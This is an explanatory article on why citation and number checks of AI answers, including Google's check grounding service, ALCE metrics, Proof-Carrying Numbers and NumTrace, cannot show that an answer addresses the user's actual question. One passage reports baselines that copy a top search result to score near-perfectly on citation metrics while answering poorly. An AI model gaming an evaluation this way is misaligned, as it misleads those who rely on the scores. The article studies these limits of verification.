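# Why checking the citations in an AI answer does not show that it answers the question

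## What do "sourced" and "answers the question" mean?

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that generates text. Companies and search engines use LLMs to answer questions about particular material, such as web pages, manuals or a firm's sales records. LLMs sometimes make things up, so developers attach sources to the answers and increasingly check the answers against those sources. A citation check tests whether the cited source supports the statement attached to it. A number check tests whether each figure in an answer matches a value in the source or in the data. An answer can pass both checks and still address a different question from the one the user asked.

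People who build these systems take that failure seriously. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, describe the dangerous case as a valid query over real tables that answers a different question, with the result written up as confidently as a right answer. In their account, the model rarely invents the number. Instead, it picks the wrong column or definition and then does the arithmetic correctly. *Never the Number* (2026), which proposes a design for such systems, adds that readers cannot tell the wrong answer from a right one when they use it.

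### Answering from documents and from databases

When the material is text, the usual design is retrieval-augmented generation. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) divides it into two stages. First, software searches a collection for documents that bear on the question. The LLM then receives the question and those documents and writes a reply, often with citations. Either stage can fail. In one case, Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries at the top of its search results, found the right page but gave the wrong reply. A user asked what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame. The overview linked to the organisation's own site, which lists Ma among its inductees, but said there was no record of his induction, according to a New York Times article that ran in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026). Because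 a linked page can contradict the answer, as it did here, a link alone does not make an answer sourced.

A relational database, by contrast, keeps its records in tables. Each row stands for one thing, such as an order, and each column holds one fact about it, such as the date. To get information out, someone has to write a query, usually in the language SQL. The database software runs the query and returns another table, which often contains a single number.

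Text-to-SQL hands the writing of the query to a model. The inputs are the user's question *q* and the schema *S*, the list of tables and their columns. Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, write the task as choosing the most probable query given those two inputs:

Q̂ = argmax Pr(Q | q, S)

Their example is a table of orders and the question "How many orders were placed in 2023?" The system has to turn "how many" into COUNT(\*), which counts rows, and "in 2023" into the condition WHERE year = 2023. They also require the result to match the question's intent. The formula has no separate term for intent, so the model must infer it from the user's words and the column names.

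A working system includes other steps besides this one. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes an agent that works over a company data platform with 70,000 datasets and more than 3,500 internal users. The agent looks for suitable tables, writes and runs the SQL, and writes up the findings. It also summarises its assumptions and links to its query results, so that users can inspect the data behind an answer.

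### The March orders

An invented example makes the problem small enough to check by eye. A shop keeps this table of orders:

| order_id | customer_id | order_date |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | A | 2 March 2026 |
| 102 | B | 5 March 2026 |
| 103 | A | 11 March 2026 |
| 104 | C | 19 March 2026 |
| 105 | A | 27 March 2026 |

The owner asks, "How many customers bought from us in March?" The system replies, "There were 5 purchases in March", and links to the table. The reply is true, and anyone who follows the link can count the five rows. But the owner asked for the number of customers, which was 3, because customer A made three of the purchases.

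The mistake in the query is small. COUNT(\*) counts rows and returns 5, while COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id) counts each customer once and returns 3. Both queries run without an error on the same five rows.

The *target quantity* is the exact quantity the user wants, specified by what is counted, for whom, over what period and by what definition. Here it is the number of different customers of this shop who placed at least one order between 1 and 31 March 2026, counting each customer_id as one customer. The system computed a related quantity for the same shop and month, but it counted something else. Statisticians call the target quantity the estimand, and *What Is Your Estimand?*, an article on method, recommends that researchers state it in precise terms that exist outside any statistical model. The same advice applies to queries. The correct answer to the owner's question, 3, is fixed before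 anyone writes any SQL, and a flawless query for something else doesn't change it.

### Four properties of an answer

"Is this answer right?" bundles together several questions, and the March reply gets different marks on each.

*Sourced*, which many authors call grounded, is the most carefully defined property. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) give a test for it in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. The system must supply a statement *s* and an identified source *P*, and an ordinary hearer must be willing to affirm "According to P, s". The source can be a paragraph or a table. For example, "According to the orders table, there were 5 purchases in March" passes easily. The test also allows some arithmetic. One of their examples adds the running times of three films (178, 179 and 201 minutes) to get 558, though they warn that such cases are harder to judge.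 Rashkin and colleagues explicitly decline to judge whether the statement is a fact, and they leave the quality of the source to other measures.

An answer is *true* if what it states is so. It is *responsive* if it supplies what the question asked for, on at least one reasonable reading of the words. And it follows the user's *interpretation* if the reading it answers is the one the user had in mind, an interpretation being one definite reading of a question, specific enough to compute. The shop's table can produce replies that lack each of these:

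| Reply to the owner | Circumstances | Sourced | True | Responsive | Intended interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "3 customers bought in March", with link | As in the table above | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "There were 5 purchases in March", with link | As in the table above | yes | yes | no | no |
| "3 customers bought in March", no link | As in the table above | no | yes | yes | yes |
| "3 customers bought in March", with link | Order 104 is a test entry that nobody deleted | yes | no | yes | yes |
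| "3 customers bought in March", with link | B and C are two accounts of one firm, and the owner counts firms | yes | yes, counting accounts | yes | no |

None of these splits is peculiar to an invented shop.

An AI answer can be correct without being supported by the sources it cites. Oumi, an AI startup, put the factual questions from a public test set to Google and examined the AI Overviews it returned. In early 2026, about 91% of the overviews Oumi could assess contained the correct answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by the pages they cited. A single unsupported side remark was enough to exclude an overview from the 39%, even if its main answer was right and supported. Oumi also compared each overview only with the passages Google had cited, and could not know what else the model had read. Google objected that the test set contains errors and does not resemble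 what people search for. However, errors in the test set would mainly affect the 91%, and could hardly explain a gap of about fifty points between the two figures.

A sourced answer can be false because its source is wrong. The BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an article on his own website that ranked the best hot-dog eaters among technology reporters. He put himself first, based on a South Dakota contest he had made up. He told Pierre-Louis in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within a day. An answer that says Germain is the best "according to Germain's website" still reports the page accurately.

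The same problem occurs in databases, where it is harder to notice. In an illustrative example from Venkat and Anjali, someone asks how many sites in one state hold a certain chemical. A query correctly counts the rows whose location column names that state and returns 2, but the true answer is 213. The query misses most of the sites because the organisation stopped filling in that column years ago and now records the state in the prefix of each site's identifier.

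*Bronston v. United States* (1973) is a well-known legal case about an answer that was true but unresponsive. At a bankruptcy hearing in 1966, a lawyer asked the film producer Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had any Swiss bank accounts. Bronston replied that his company had had one in Zurich for about six months. This was true, but he left out a personal account he had held in Geneva for nearly five years, and a jury convicted him of perjury. The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction. Chief Justice Burger wrote that the perjury statute does not cover an answer that is literally true but unresponsive, though he conceded that in casual conversation a listener might reasonably take the reply to mean that Bronston had never had a personal account. The shop owner could make a similar mistake, since someone who asks for a number of customers and receives a 5 may well write down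 5 customers.

Burger's opinion also covers the reverse case. The trial judge had imagined a person who entered a store 50 times in a day and, when asked how many times, said five. Burger observed in a footnote that this answer is responsive but understates the number. He also held that one should judge an answer's truth against the question it purports to answer, never in isolation. That may be sensible for a court, but for AI answers it is more useful to judge the sentence on its own and treat responsiveness separately, because a citation check compares the sentence with the source.

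Tests of AI systems also show that sourcing and responsiveness are different. Daitx and Amar (2025), in *Domain-Grounded Evaluation of LLMs in International Student Knowledge*, tested models on questions from people who want to study abroad. They scored faithfulness, meaning whether the question and the supplied references support each claim, and separately scored relevance, meaning how directly the reply addressed the question, whatever its evidence. Google's Gemini models scored highest on faithfulness and Anthropic's Claude models on relevance. An open-source model scored lowest on faithfulness but still ranked high on relevance, which would be unlikely if the two scores measured the same thing. Absolute performance was broadly similar across vendors, and newer models have since replaced most of those tested, so the ranking itself matters little now.

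The intended interpretation is the hardest of the four to see from outside, because the evidence for it is partly in the user's head. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an employee asks about business growth without naming dates. OpenAI's agent asks for clarification and, if it gets no reply, may assume the last seven days or the last thirty. Either figure would be responsive, but at most one is the figure the employee had in mind. An employee who used the company's data platform complained of a similar problem with the data, where fairly similar tables differ in whether they include people who were not logged in. Either table gives a count of users, but it may not be the count the user meant.

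Bronston's lawyers also tried an argument of this kind. The appeals court in *United States v. Bronston* noted that "you" in "Have you ever?" could be singular, meaning Bronston alone, or plural, including his company. If it was plural, the Zurich account was at least part of a responsive answer. The court still held that the question was clear enough to answer.

### An older name for the problem

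Statisticians met this failure long before there were language models. Their students learn early about two kinds of error in testing a hypothesis: rejecting one that is true and failing to reject one that is false. Kimball (1957), in *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting*, added another, "giving the right answer to the wrong problem". (The psychologist Henry Kaiser later used the same name for getting the direction of an effect wrong, which is a different matter.)

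In one of Kimball's cases, a researcher had computed two correlations and telephoned a statistician friend to ask how to test whether they were equal. The statistician, who disliked long calls, named a standard method and told him where to find an example. When they later met at a seminar, the statistician learned that both correlations involved the same third variable, measured on the same subjects. The correlations were therefore not independent, so the method did not apply, although it was correct for the problem the statistician had imagined on the phone.

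Kimball blamed inadequate communication on both sides, since the researcher leaves things out and the consultant does not ask. He observed that the consultant usually gives the right answer to the question asked, but that this question often has little bearing on the real problem. His category therefore covers more than cases like the March reply, which fails to answer the question as the owner worded it. If the owner had carelessly typed "How many sales did we make in March?" while wanting to know about customers, the answer 5 would have been responsive, and Kimball would still have counted it as an error of the third kind.

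He doubted that anyone could say how common such errors were. They become known only when somebody corrects them, he wrote, and for each one corrected there must be many that remain unknown.

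## What does a citation or number check test?

The shop's reply, "There were 5 purchases in March", would pass both a citation check and a number check, because neither compares the answer with the owner's question.

### Citation checks

In a citation check, software splits an answer into statements, usually one per sentence, and pairs each statement with the passages cited for it. A person or a model then decides whether those passages support the statement. Developers often average these verdicts into a score for the whole answer.

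People did these checks before models did. Rashkin and colleagues wrote their "According to P, s" test for human annotators and named the framework Attributable to Identified Sources. They had to handle sentences that make no sense outside the conversation, which are common. In their example, a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, and then asks how old he was when it came out. The system replies "25 years old". The annotator can't check that phrase against a source on its own, so they first use the conversation to expand it into something like "George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* came out", and then compare that with the source.

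The annotator uses the user's question only to work out what the reply means. If the system had answered the question about Harrison's age with "*Wonderwall Music* was George Harrison's first solo album", the annotator would understand the sentence, find it in the source and pass it.

The annotators first read the reply without the source and decide whether they understand all of it. Rashkin and colleagues hide the source at this stage because annotators who can see it may forgive an unclear reply. The annotators then see the source and decide whether it supports everything in the reply. A reply fails if even one detail is unsupported or if its wording misrepresents the source. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave out relevance, among other qualities, so that they can measure attribution separately.

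Human annotation is expensive and hard to reproduce, so Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, gave the judgement to a model. Their benchmark (a standard test for comparing AI systems) is called ALCE. It uses an entailment model, which takes two texts and outputs 1 if the first establishes the second and 0 if it does not. Write this as φ(passages, statement). For a statement *s* with a set of cited passages *C*, the definition of citation recall is:

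recall of s = 1 if C is not empty and φ(C, s) = 1; otherwise 0

The model reads all the passages in *C* as one text, so two passages can support a statement together. The answer's citation recall is the average over its statements.

Citation precision is meant to expose padding. A citation *c* is irrelevant if it does not support the statement alone and the remaining passages support it without *c*:

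c is irrelevant if φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1

A citation scores 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The answer's citation precision is the average over all its citations.

Suppose that the shop also keeps written reports, and that the owner puts the question about customers to a system that searches them. It finds three passages:

- P1: "The shop received five orders in March 2026."
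- P2: "The March orders left the Mill Road warehouse within two days."
- P3: "The Mill Road warehouse is in Leeds."

The system writes three sentences, with these scores:

| Statement | Cited passages | Recall | Precision of each citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There were 5 purchases in March." | P1, P3 | 1 | P1: 1, P3: 0 |
| "The March orders left from Leeds." | P2, P3 | 1 | P2: 1, P3: 1 |
| "The March orders left within one day." | P2 | 0 | P2: 0 |

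Citation recall is 2/3 and citation precision is 3/5. P3 scores 0 beside the sentence about purchases, because P1 supports that sentence on its own. It scores 1 beside the sentence about Leeds, because P2 does not mention Leeds. The last sentence fails because an order that leaves "within two days" may take longer than one day.

Both faults are easy to repair. If the system changes "one day" to "two days" and drops the stray citation of P3, the reply scores 1 on both measures but still does not give the owner the number of customers who bought anything.

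Neither formula includes the question, so researchers who want to measure relevance have to add a separate score for it. *MAVIS* (Song, Park and Kim, 2026), a benchmark for questions about images, uses both kinds of score. Its citation recall averages s(aᵢ, Cᵢ), which measures how well the cited documents Cᵢ support the sentence aᵢ. Its relevance score averages r(aᵢ, Q, I), where Q is the user's question and I is the user's image. Commercial tools also separate the two. For example, Oracle's *RAG evaluation metrics for monitoring agents in AI Agent Studio* lists groundedness and answer relevance as different metrics.

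Gao and colleagues knew that a system could score well on citations without answering well, and they tested two ways of cheating on their benchmark, ALCE. The first copied the top search result and cited it. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, this scored 99.4 out of 100 for both citation recall and citation precision, while ChatGPT, writing its own answers, scored 73.6 for recall. The second copied only the first two sentences of the top result and scored 98.7 on both measures, but those sentences contained only 18.9% of the short answers that the benchmark expected, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT's answers. ALCE therefore scores correctness and fluency as well as citations. However, the correctness score depends on a list of expected answers, which a system answering live questions does not have.

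### How reliable is the model that does the checking?

The entailment model can also misjudge support. Gao and colleagues found that it agreed with human annotators on 85.1% of the recall judgements and 77.6% of the precision judgements. Agreement on precision was lower because the model can't label support as partial. If a passage supports half of a statement and the other citations support all of it, the formula marks that passage as irrelevant, though a reader might find it useful. Song and colleagues later used a large language model as the grader and gave half marks for partial support.

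An automatic scorer that agrees with human verdicts on one collection of answers may not agree with them on another. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, audited eight such scorers, each of which takes a statement and its evidence and returns a number. The scorers ranged from a simple count of shared words to models built to judge support. The main audit compared their numbers with human verdicts on 1,610 items from four datasets, and a further test used a separate dataset, HAGRID.

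They measured success by AUROC, which is the chance that a scorer ranks a randomly chosen supported statement above a randomly chosen unsupported one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. These are some of the results:

| Scorer | AttributedQA (short claims) | LFQA (long answers) | ExpertQA | HAGRID (long answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 0.634 | 0.802 | 0.539 | 0.752 |
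| BERTScore, a measure of similar wording | 0.692 | 0.909 | 0.569 | 0.793 |
| A general entailment model | 0.904 | 0.531 | 0.565 | 0.800 |
| MiniCheck, a purpose-built checker | 0.884 | 0.852 | 0.577 | 0.791 |

The general entailment model is the best of the eight on AttributedQA but close to guessing on LFQA, where even counting shared words works far better. Long evidence may explain the drop. Long answers alone can't, because the same model also comes first on HAGRID, which has long answers but short evidence. Another entailment model, with different training, reached 0.720 on LFQA, so not all entailment models fail there. None of the eight worked well on ExpertQA, where the best reached only 0.618.

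Ding and colleagues tested whether any of eight scorers stayed statistically close to the best one on every dataset, and none did. They also tried the obvious rule of choosing the scorer with the best average on three datasets and using it on the fourth. The chosen scorer's AUROC was on average 0.172 lower than that of the best scorer for the fourth dataset. When MiniCheck was used on every dataset, the gap was 0.044.

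Claude Opus 4.8 did better as a judge model, meaning a language model that grades another model's answer. It scored between 0.73 and 0.92 on the four main datasets. But it cost about a hundred times as much as the automatic scorers, could give different verdicts on the same input, and returned no usable score for 15% of the items.

The audit covers only English data and single statements. It does not test whether changing the scorer would change how whole AI systems rank. Still, a company that buys a citation check with good published results cannot be sure it will work on the company's own documents. Ding and colleagues advise developers to have people label a sample of their own data and to use that sample to choose a scorer.

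### Google's check grounding service

Google sells a citation check that a chatbot can run on each reply before the user sees it. Its Google Cloud documentation, *Check grounding with RAG*, lists three required inputs: the text to check, a set of up to 200 reference texts called facts, and a citation threshold between 0 and 1. A higher threshold yields fewer but stronger citations. Google says the check takes less than half a second.

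The service treats each sentence as a claim and counts it as grounded only if the facts support all of it. It returns citations for the grounded sentences and an overall support score between 0 and 1, which is roughly the share of claims the facts support. It exempts sentences such as "Here is what I found", which need no source.

In the documentation's example, the facts are two short descriptions of the film *Titanic*. A reply that names James Cameron as the director scores 0.99. If the reply adds that the film "starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet", the score falls to 0.54, and the sentence about the actors gets no citation because Pitt was not in the film, even though Winslet was. Citation checks are meant to catch this kind of invention.

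Another reply in the same example scores 0.99 even though one of its citations looks wrong. The reply says the film came out in 1997, but the documentation shows it citing the description that doesn't mention 1997 instead of the one that does. This may be a slip in the documentation.

Developers can also switch on a score for each claim, which reports how well the facts support each sentence. They do not supply the user's question for this score either. The reply "Titanic was directed by James Cameron" would therefore produce the same request and get the same assessment whether the user had asked who directed the film or who wrote its music. A comparison with the facts cannot show as much as Google Cloud claims when it says that the support score serves "to indicate the overall accuracy of the response".

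### Number checks

An AI answer can cite the correct source and still give the wrong number. The World Bank's *Strengthening governance and trust in AI-based data dissemination with Proof-Carrying Numbers* argues for checking the figures themselves because a citation shows where a number supposedly came from, but not that the source contains it. A model that retrieves the right figure from the Bank's economic statistics can still round it, merge it with others or replace it.

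The Bank's remedy is a protocol that Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, set out with definitions and proofs. It compares each tagged number with stored data at the moment of display. The stored data come as records, which Solatorio calls claims. (In the work on citations, a claim is a sentence in the answer. Here it is an entry in the data.) His running example is the growth of the Philippine economy:

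| Field of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | clm_7ef6 |
| Indicator | GDP growth |
| Entity | The Philippines |
| Time | 2024 |
| Value | 5.7 |
| Unit | % |
| Metadata | Details such as the dataset version |

The protocol works in four steps.

1. The language model reads the user's question and requests data. A retriever, the component that fetches data, returns a set of records.
2. The model writes its reply. It puts each number inside a tag that carries the identifier of the matching record and can also name a matching rule.
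3. A separate program, the verifier, uses the identifier to find the record. It converts the number to the record's unit and compares the two values.
4. The interface puts a check mark beside a number that passes and a warning beside one that fails. A number without a tag appears with no mark.

In the comparison, let *v* be the number in the reply and *v\** the value in the record. Solatorio defines four matching rules:

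| Rule | When the number passes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | v = v\* | 5.7 for 5.7 |
| Rounded | v and v\* are equal after rounding to a set number of decimals | 6 for 5.7, with no decimals |
| Alias | v times a permitted scale equals v\* | 3K for 3,000 |
| Tolerance | v lies within a set margin of v\*, and the number carries a word such as "about" | "about 5.8" for 5.7, with a margin of 0.2 |

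The margin in the tolerance rule can be a fixed amount, a fraction of the record's value, or the larger of the two. A policy specifies which rules apply, and a number passes if it satisfies at least one of them. Solatorio suggests exact equality for drug doses, agreement to one decimal place for economic growth, and a tolerance with words like "roughly" for journalism.

Whether a figure passes depends heavily on the policy. Solatorio first gives "6%" as an example of a wrong figure for Philippine growth, which is officially 5.7%, but later shows that a tagged 6 passes if the policy allows rounding to a whole number. The rule rounds both values before comparing them, so 6.4% would also pass under that policy.

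A strict policy can instead flag acceptable figures. In the demonstration, the database held the growth rate as 5.69201612823412 and the model wrote 5.69%. This failed the exact rule, so the interface displayed a warning beside the figure, even though economists would accept the rounding.

### What the theorems guarantee

Solatorio proves several properties of the protocol, two of which matter most. *Soundness* means that if the verifier marks a number as verified, the retrieved set contains a record that the number matches under the policy. *Fail-closed* behaviour means that a number counts as unverified if it has no tag, its tag points to a nonexistent record, or it fails the comparison.

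The proofs are short because the properties follow directly from the design. Every number starts out as unverified, and the verifier changes that status only when it finds a match. A model cannot make a number verified by writing a check mark in its reply, because the display software works out the status and ignores check marks in the reply. Loosening a policy can add verified numbers but never remove one. The comparison takes very little computing time.

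These guarantees handle two common errors well. If a model invents a growth rate, no record matches it, so the number either goes untagged or fails the check. If the model tags the right record but writes the wrong digits, the number also fails, unless the policy is loose enough to allow the error. No second model has to judge whether the number looks plausible. The World Bank adds that a system's average accuracy is of little use to a policymaker or journalist, who needs to know about the specific figure on the screen.

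The protocol depends on the model to tag its numbers. If it fails to tag a correct number, the number appears without a mark, and users may conclude that the system is unreliable. Solatorio mentions early experiments in which prompting or light training got models to tag a reasonable share of their numbers, but he gives no figures and says this needs more testing.

### The choice of record

Soundness guarantees a match with a record in the retrieved set, but that set may not hold the record the user needed. In Solatorio's notation, the retriever turns the user's query *q* into the set of records *C*. The verifier then computes A(y, C; Π), where *y* is the text of the reply and Π is the policy. Because *q* is not an input to this computation, the verifier cannot test whether the retrieved records suit the query.

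In the demonstration, the model chooses which indicator to use. A user asks for the GDP growth of the Philippines in 2024. The model looks through the available indicators, picks "GDP growth (annual %)" as the most relevant and fetches the value for 2024. That is a sensible choice for this question. But if the user had asked for growth in GDP *per person* and the model had picked the same indicator, the retriever would have returned the same record, and 5.7 would have passed under a policy of one decimal, with every theorem still holding.

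The matching rules also use only the record's value and unit, not its indicator, entity or time. If the model wrote that Indonesia's economy grew by 5.7% and tagged the number with the Philippine record, the number would match and receive its check mark. The verifier could not catch this mistake, but an attentive reader could, because the interface can show details of the record when the reader points at the mark.

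Similarly, suppose the shop's software passes the result of the March orders query to the model as a record with the value 5, and the model copies the 5 into its reply. The protocol verifies the number because the comparison starts after the query has run. It does not yet verify figures that the model calculates from several records, such as ratios and totals. Solatorio leaves those to future work and plans to recompute them from the records. That would catch bad arithmetic, but it would not show whether the ratio was the one the user wanted.

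Solatorio acknowledges that the mark does not mean that the dataset is true or that the model's reasoning is sound, and that it does not cover facts that are not numbers. He lists "overconfidence in scope" among the risks, because users may take the mark as a guarantee that the whole answer is correct, and he wants interfaces to state its limits. The World Bank now offers the protocol as standalone software packages and suggests uses in finance, medicine, law and education. According to the project page, people will see "which figures are backed by proof". A reader who sees that phrase beside a check mark could easily assume that the whole answer is correct.

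## Why can an answer pass the check and still miss the question?

The reason lies in what a sourcing check takes as input, so a more accurate checker would not help. The argument has three steps:

1. A pure sourcing check, whether of citations or of numbers, takes only an answer and a source.
2. Its verdict on a given answer and source is therefore the same whatever the user asked.
3. Whether the answer is responsive does depend on what the user asked.

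Passing the citation check does not show that an answer addresses the question. The same answer would pass whatever question had been asked, so if passing showed that it addressed one question, it would show that it addressed all of them.

Google's check grounding service and the comparison in Proof-Carrying Numbers both fit this description. A judge model may give different verdicts on the same input, but if it never receives the question, those differences can't depend on the question.

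The March orders show how this works. Suppose the system always replies "There were 5 purchases in March", with a link to the table, and only the owner's question changes:

| The owner's question | Sourcing check | Does the reply answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| How many purchases were there in March? | pass | yes |
| How many customers bought from us in March? | pass | no |
| How many purchases were there in April? | pass | no |
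| Did more than five customers buy from us in March? | pass | yes |

The middle column cannot change, because the reply and the table are the same in every row. In the last row, the answer is no, because each order has one customer, so five purchases cannot have come from more than five customers. The reply answers that question without mentioning customers, so matching its words to the words of the question would not reliably show whether it answers the question either.

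Other kinds of check have the same limit, since a figure can match everything it is compared with and still be wrong about something the check leaves out. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a study of what AI needs before regulated firms can use it, describes the safeguards on its own figures. One program computes the statistics, a second recomputes them with different algorithms, and an audit compares every number in the text with a register of verified claims. These safeguards caught two programming errors but missed a mistake in an answer key, even though a further step re-derived the keys from the documents. The mistake was found only because a result looked implausible.

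### What counts as an answer

The table above relies on an intuitive sense of what answers a question, which philosophers and linguists have tried to make exact. One view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* traces to C. L. Hamblin, is that a question presents a choice between propositions that count as possible answers. It is hard to say which propositions count. If someone asks who is coming to dinner, "Paul is coming" is a possible answer on Hamblin's account, but "Only Paul and Nina are coming" is not, and *Questions* finds no clear criterion for the difference.

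Groenendijk and Stokhof (1984) use a stricter definition in *On the Semantics of Questions and the Pragmatics of Answers*. A question divides all the ways the world might be, which they call indices, into cells that do not overlap and together cover every possibility. Each cell is one complete answer. For "How many customers bought from us in March?", one cell contains the possibilities in which no customers bought in March, another those in which exactly one did, and so on.

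A reply rules out the possibilities in which it is false. Let *Q* be the set of cells, *J* the possibilities that fit what the questioner already believes, and *a* the possibilities in which the reply is true. The cells that remain open after the reply are:

{ c in Q : c ∩ J ∩ a is not empty }

If one cell remains, the reply is a complete answer. If several remain, but fewer than before, it is a partial answer. If all the cells that were open before are still open, the reply is off topic, however much else it tells the questioner. (Strictly, Groenendijk and Stokhof count a complete answer as a special case of a partial one.)

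Suppose the owner has no idea how many people bought in March, but knows that each order has one customer:

| Reply | Numbers of customers still possible | Type of reply |
|---|---|---|
| "3 customers bought in March" | 3 | complete answer |
| "There were 5 purchases in March" | 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 | partial answer |
| "Customer A bought something in March" | 1 or more | partial answer |
| "The Mill Road warehouse is in Leeds" | any | off topic |

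All four replies would pass a citation check if they cited a suitable source. The reply about purchases partly answers the owner's question, since it rules out zero customers and more than five. It also fully answers a different question, about purchases. It is still unresponsive because it doesn't give the number the owner asked for, but it is much easier to mistake for an answer than a remark about a warehouse.

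An off-topic reply can also repeat the question's key terms. In the encyclopedia's example, the question is who was President of the USA in 1978, and the reply is that someone over three inches tall was. The reply is true and names the right office and year, but most theorists would not count it as an answer. It eliminates none of the cells because it rules out no candidate.

The definition includes the questioner's beliefs because, as Groenendijk and Stokhof argue, a question marks a gap in someone's information, and what fills the gap depends on what that person already believes. If the owner believes that nobody buys twice in a month, "There were 5 purchases in March" leaves only one cell open, the one with five customers. That answer is wrong, because customer A bought three times. Groenendijk and Stokhof show that, in general, a true statement can give someone a false answer when it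 combines with a false belief. Users of AI systems often believe that the system computed what they asked for, and this belief can mislead them in the same way.

The definition doesn't fit every reply to a question. "Count the different entries in the customer_id column" doesn't rule out any number of customers, but it tells the owner how to find the number. Groenendijk and Stokhof discuss such indirect answers and admit they can define them only informally. Conditional questions, such as "If Ann is coming, will Bill come as well?", also fit the definition badly. A later theory, inquisitive semantics, therefore counts any response that resolves the issue as an answer and lets answers overlap. These problems rarely matter for "how many" and "how much" questions, because exactly one number is correct in each possibility, provided everyone agrees what to count.

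### Wrong quantity, false label, open question

A system can put a real number in front of the owner and still fail in three quite different ways. In each row below, the owner has asked how many customers bought in March:

| Failure | Reply | Number check | Careful citation check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong quantity: the reply truthfully reports something else | "There were 5 purchases in March" | passes it | passes it |
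| False label: the reply describes the number in the question's words, but the number measures something else | "5 customers bought in March" | passes it | can catch it |
| Open question: the question has two readings, and the reply follows the one the owner did not intend | "3 customers bought in March", when B and C are accounts of one firm and the owner counts firms | passes it | passes it |

A model can easily put a false label on a correct number. The query counts rows and returns 5, and the model then reports the result in the owner's words, as 5 customers. A check that compares only the numbers passes, because both are 5. A citation check that compares the whole sentence with the orders table should reject it, because the table lists only three different customers.

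However, this works only if the checker can see the orders table. Many systems would cite the query's result instead, which is a single cell containing 5. If the column heading is "count", the checker cannot tell what the 5 counts. If the model's query named the column "customers", the result appears to support the false sentence, and even a careful checker would pass it.

Zhu, White and colleagues (2026), in *NumTrace*, measured how often this kind of error gets past a number check. They gave three AI systems 540 questions about documents that American companies and investment managers file with the financial regulator. They then applied three tests to each number in the replies:

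- *Value*: do the digits and the arithmetic match the source?
- *Binding*: does the number belong to the entity, concept, period, unit and scope that the reply gives it?
- *Support*: is the source authoritative, and does it back both the number and its description?

One question was how many shares in the games company Take-Two Interactive the Point72 group of investment firms held at the end of 2022. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 256, but the group held 2,854,645. The answer passes on value because 256 is in the filing. It fails on binding because 256 is the holding of one firm in the group, and on support because the cited row does not back a statement about the whole group.

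Zhu and colleagues call this error "right number, wrong account". Let *V* be 1 if a number passes on value and 0 if it fails, and define *B* in the same way for binding. Then V(1 − B) equals 1 only when the number passes on value and fails on binding. The average of V(1 − B) over all *N* scored numbers gives the error rate:

rate = (1/N) × Σ V(1 − B)

| System | Numbers scored | Pass on value | Pass on binding | Right number, wrong account |
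|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,454 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 6.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,347 | 98.8% | 94.7% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1,568 | 95.2% | 84.6% | 14.9% |

The systems rarely miscopied a number. Depending on the system, between 67.5% and 81.8% of the numbers that failed any test were correct numbers attached to the wrong account. Some numbers were wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. In one case, Claude wrote "$0.54 million" for a figure of $542, which passed the value test because that test ignores scale. Questions about groups of firms were the hardest. About 91% of the numbers in those replies passed the value test, but fewer than half passed the binding test, often because a system had reported one firm's holding as the group's.

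These errors include correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs, which Zhu and colleagues describe as a wrong answer but not always a mislabelled number. Without those cases, correct numbers attached to the wrong account still make up 54% to 72% of the remaining failures. The group results come from only nine groups, and every system used a basic search tool that often missed the evidence the system needed. A financial analyst who reviewed a sample found that the automatic scorer was sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient. On group questions it was too lenient, and the analyst rejected 11 of the 14 sampled numbers that it had passed on binding.

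To run the binding test, Zhu and colleagues had to establish what the numbers in the filings mean. They wrote 216 rules to do this, 194 of which were their own design choices. A company would need something similar for its own data before it could catch false labels as reliably. Zhu and colleagues have not tested a monitor that works without reference answers.

Correcting the label would not have answered the question about Point72. If GPT-6 Astra had written that one firm in the group held 256 shares, the sentence would have been true and the filing would have supported it, but the user would still not know how many shares the group held.

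### Checks that include the question

Some checks do use the question. In *Attributed Question Answering*, Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022) had systems give a short answer to each question and a supporting paragraph from Wikipedia. Five people then judged each answer using the two-stage test of Rashkin and colleagues, first for clarity and then for support, both "in the context of the question". An answer counted as attributable if most of the five passed it at both stages.

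Bohnet and colleagues also used an automatic version, AutoAIS, in which an entailment model tests whether the paragraph establishes the claim that the question and answer make together. If the question is when the first dinosaurs lived and the answer is "230 million years ago", the paragraph has to establish that the first dinosaurs lived 230 million years ago.

The argument from missing input does not apply to such a check, at least for short answers. If the shop's system had replied with just "5", the check would have used the question to expand it to "5 customers bought from us in March", which the table contradicts. A one-word reply can therefore be safer to check than a full sentence. "There were 5 purchases in March" makes sense without the question, and neither stage of the test covers whether it is what the user wanted.

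Including the question in the check does not settle which reading the user meant either. One test question in Bohnet and colleagues' study was where the tea in the Boston Tea Party came from. The reference answers were England and the East India Company, but a system answered China. The paragraph it cited mentions tea from China and a shipment sent by the East India Company, so it supports one answer about where the tea originated and another about who sent it. The judges reasonably accepted China, but a user who wanted to know who sent the tea would not have learned that from the answer.

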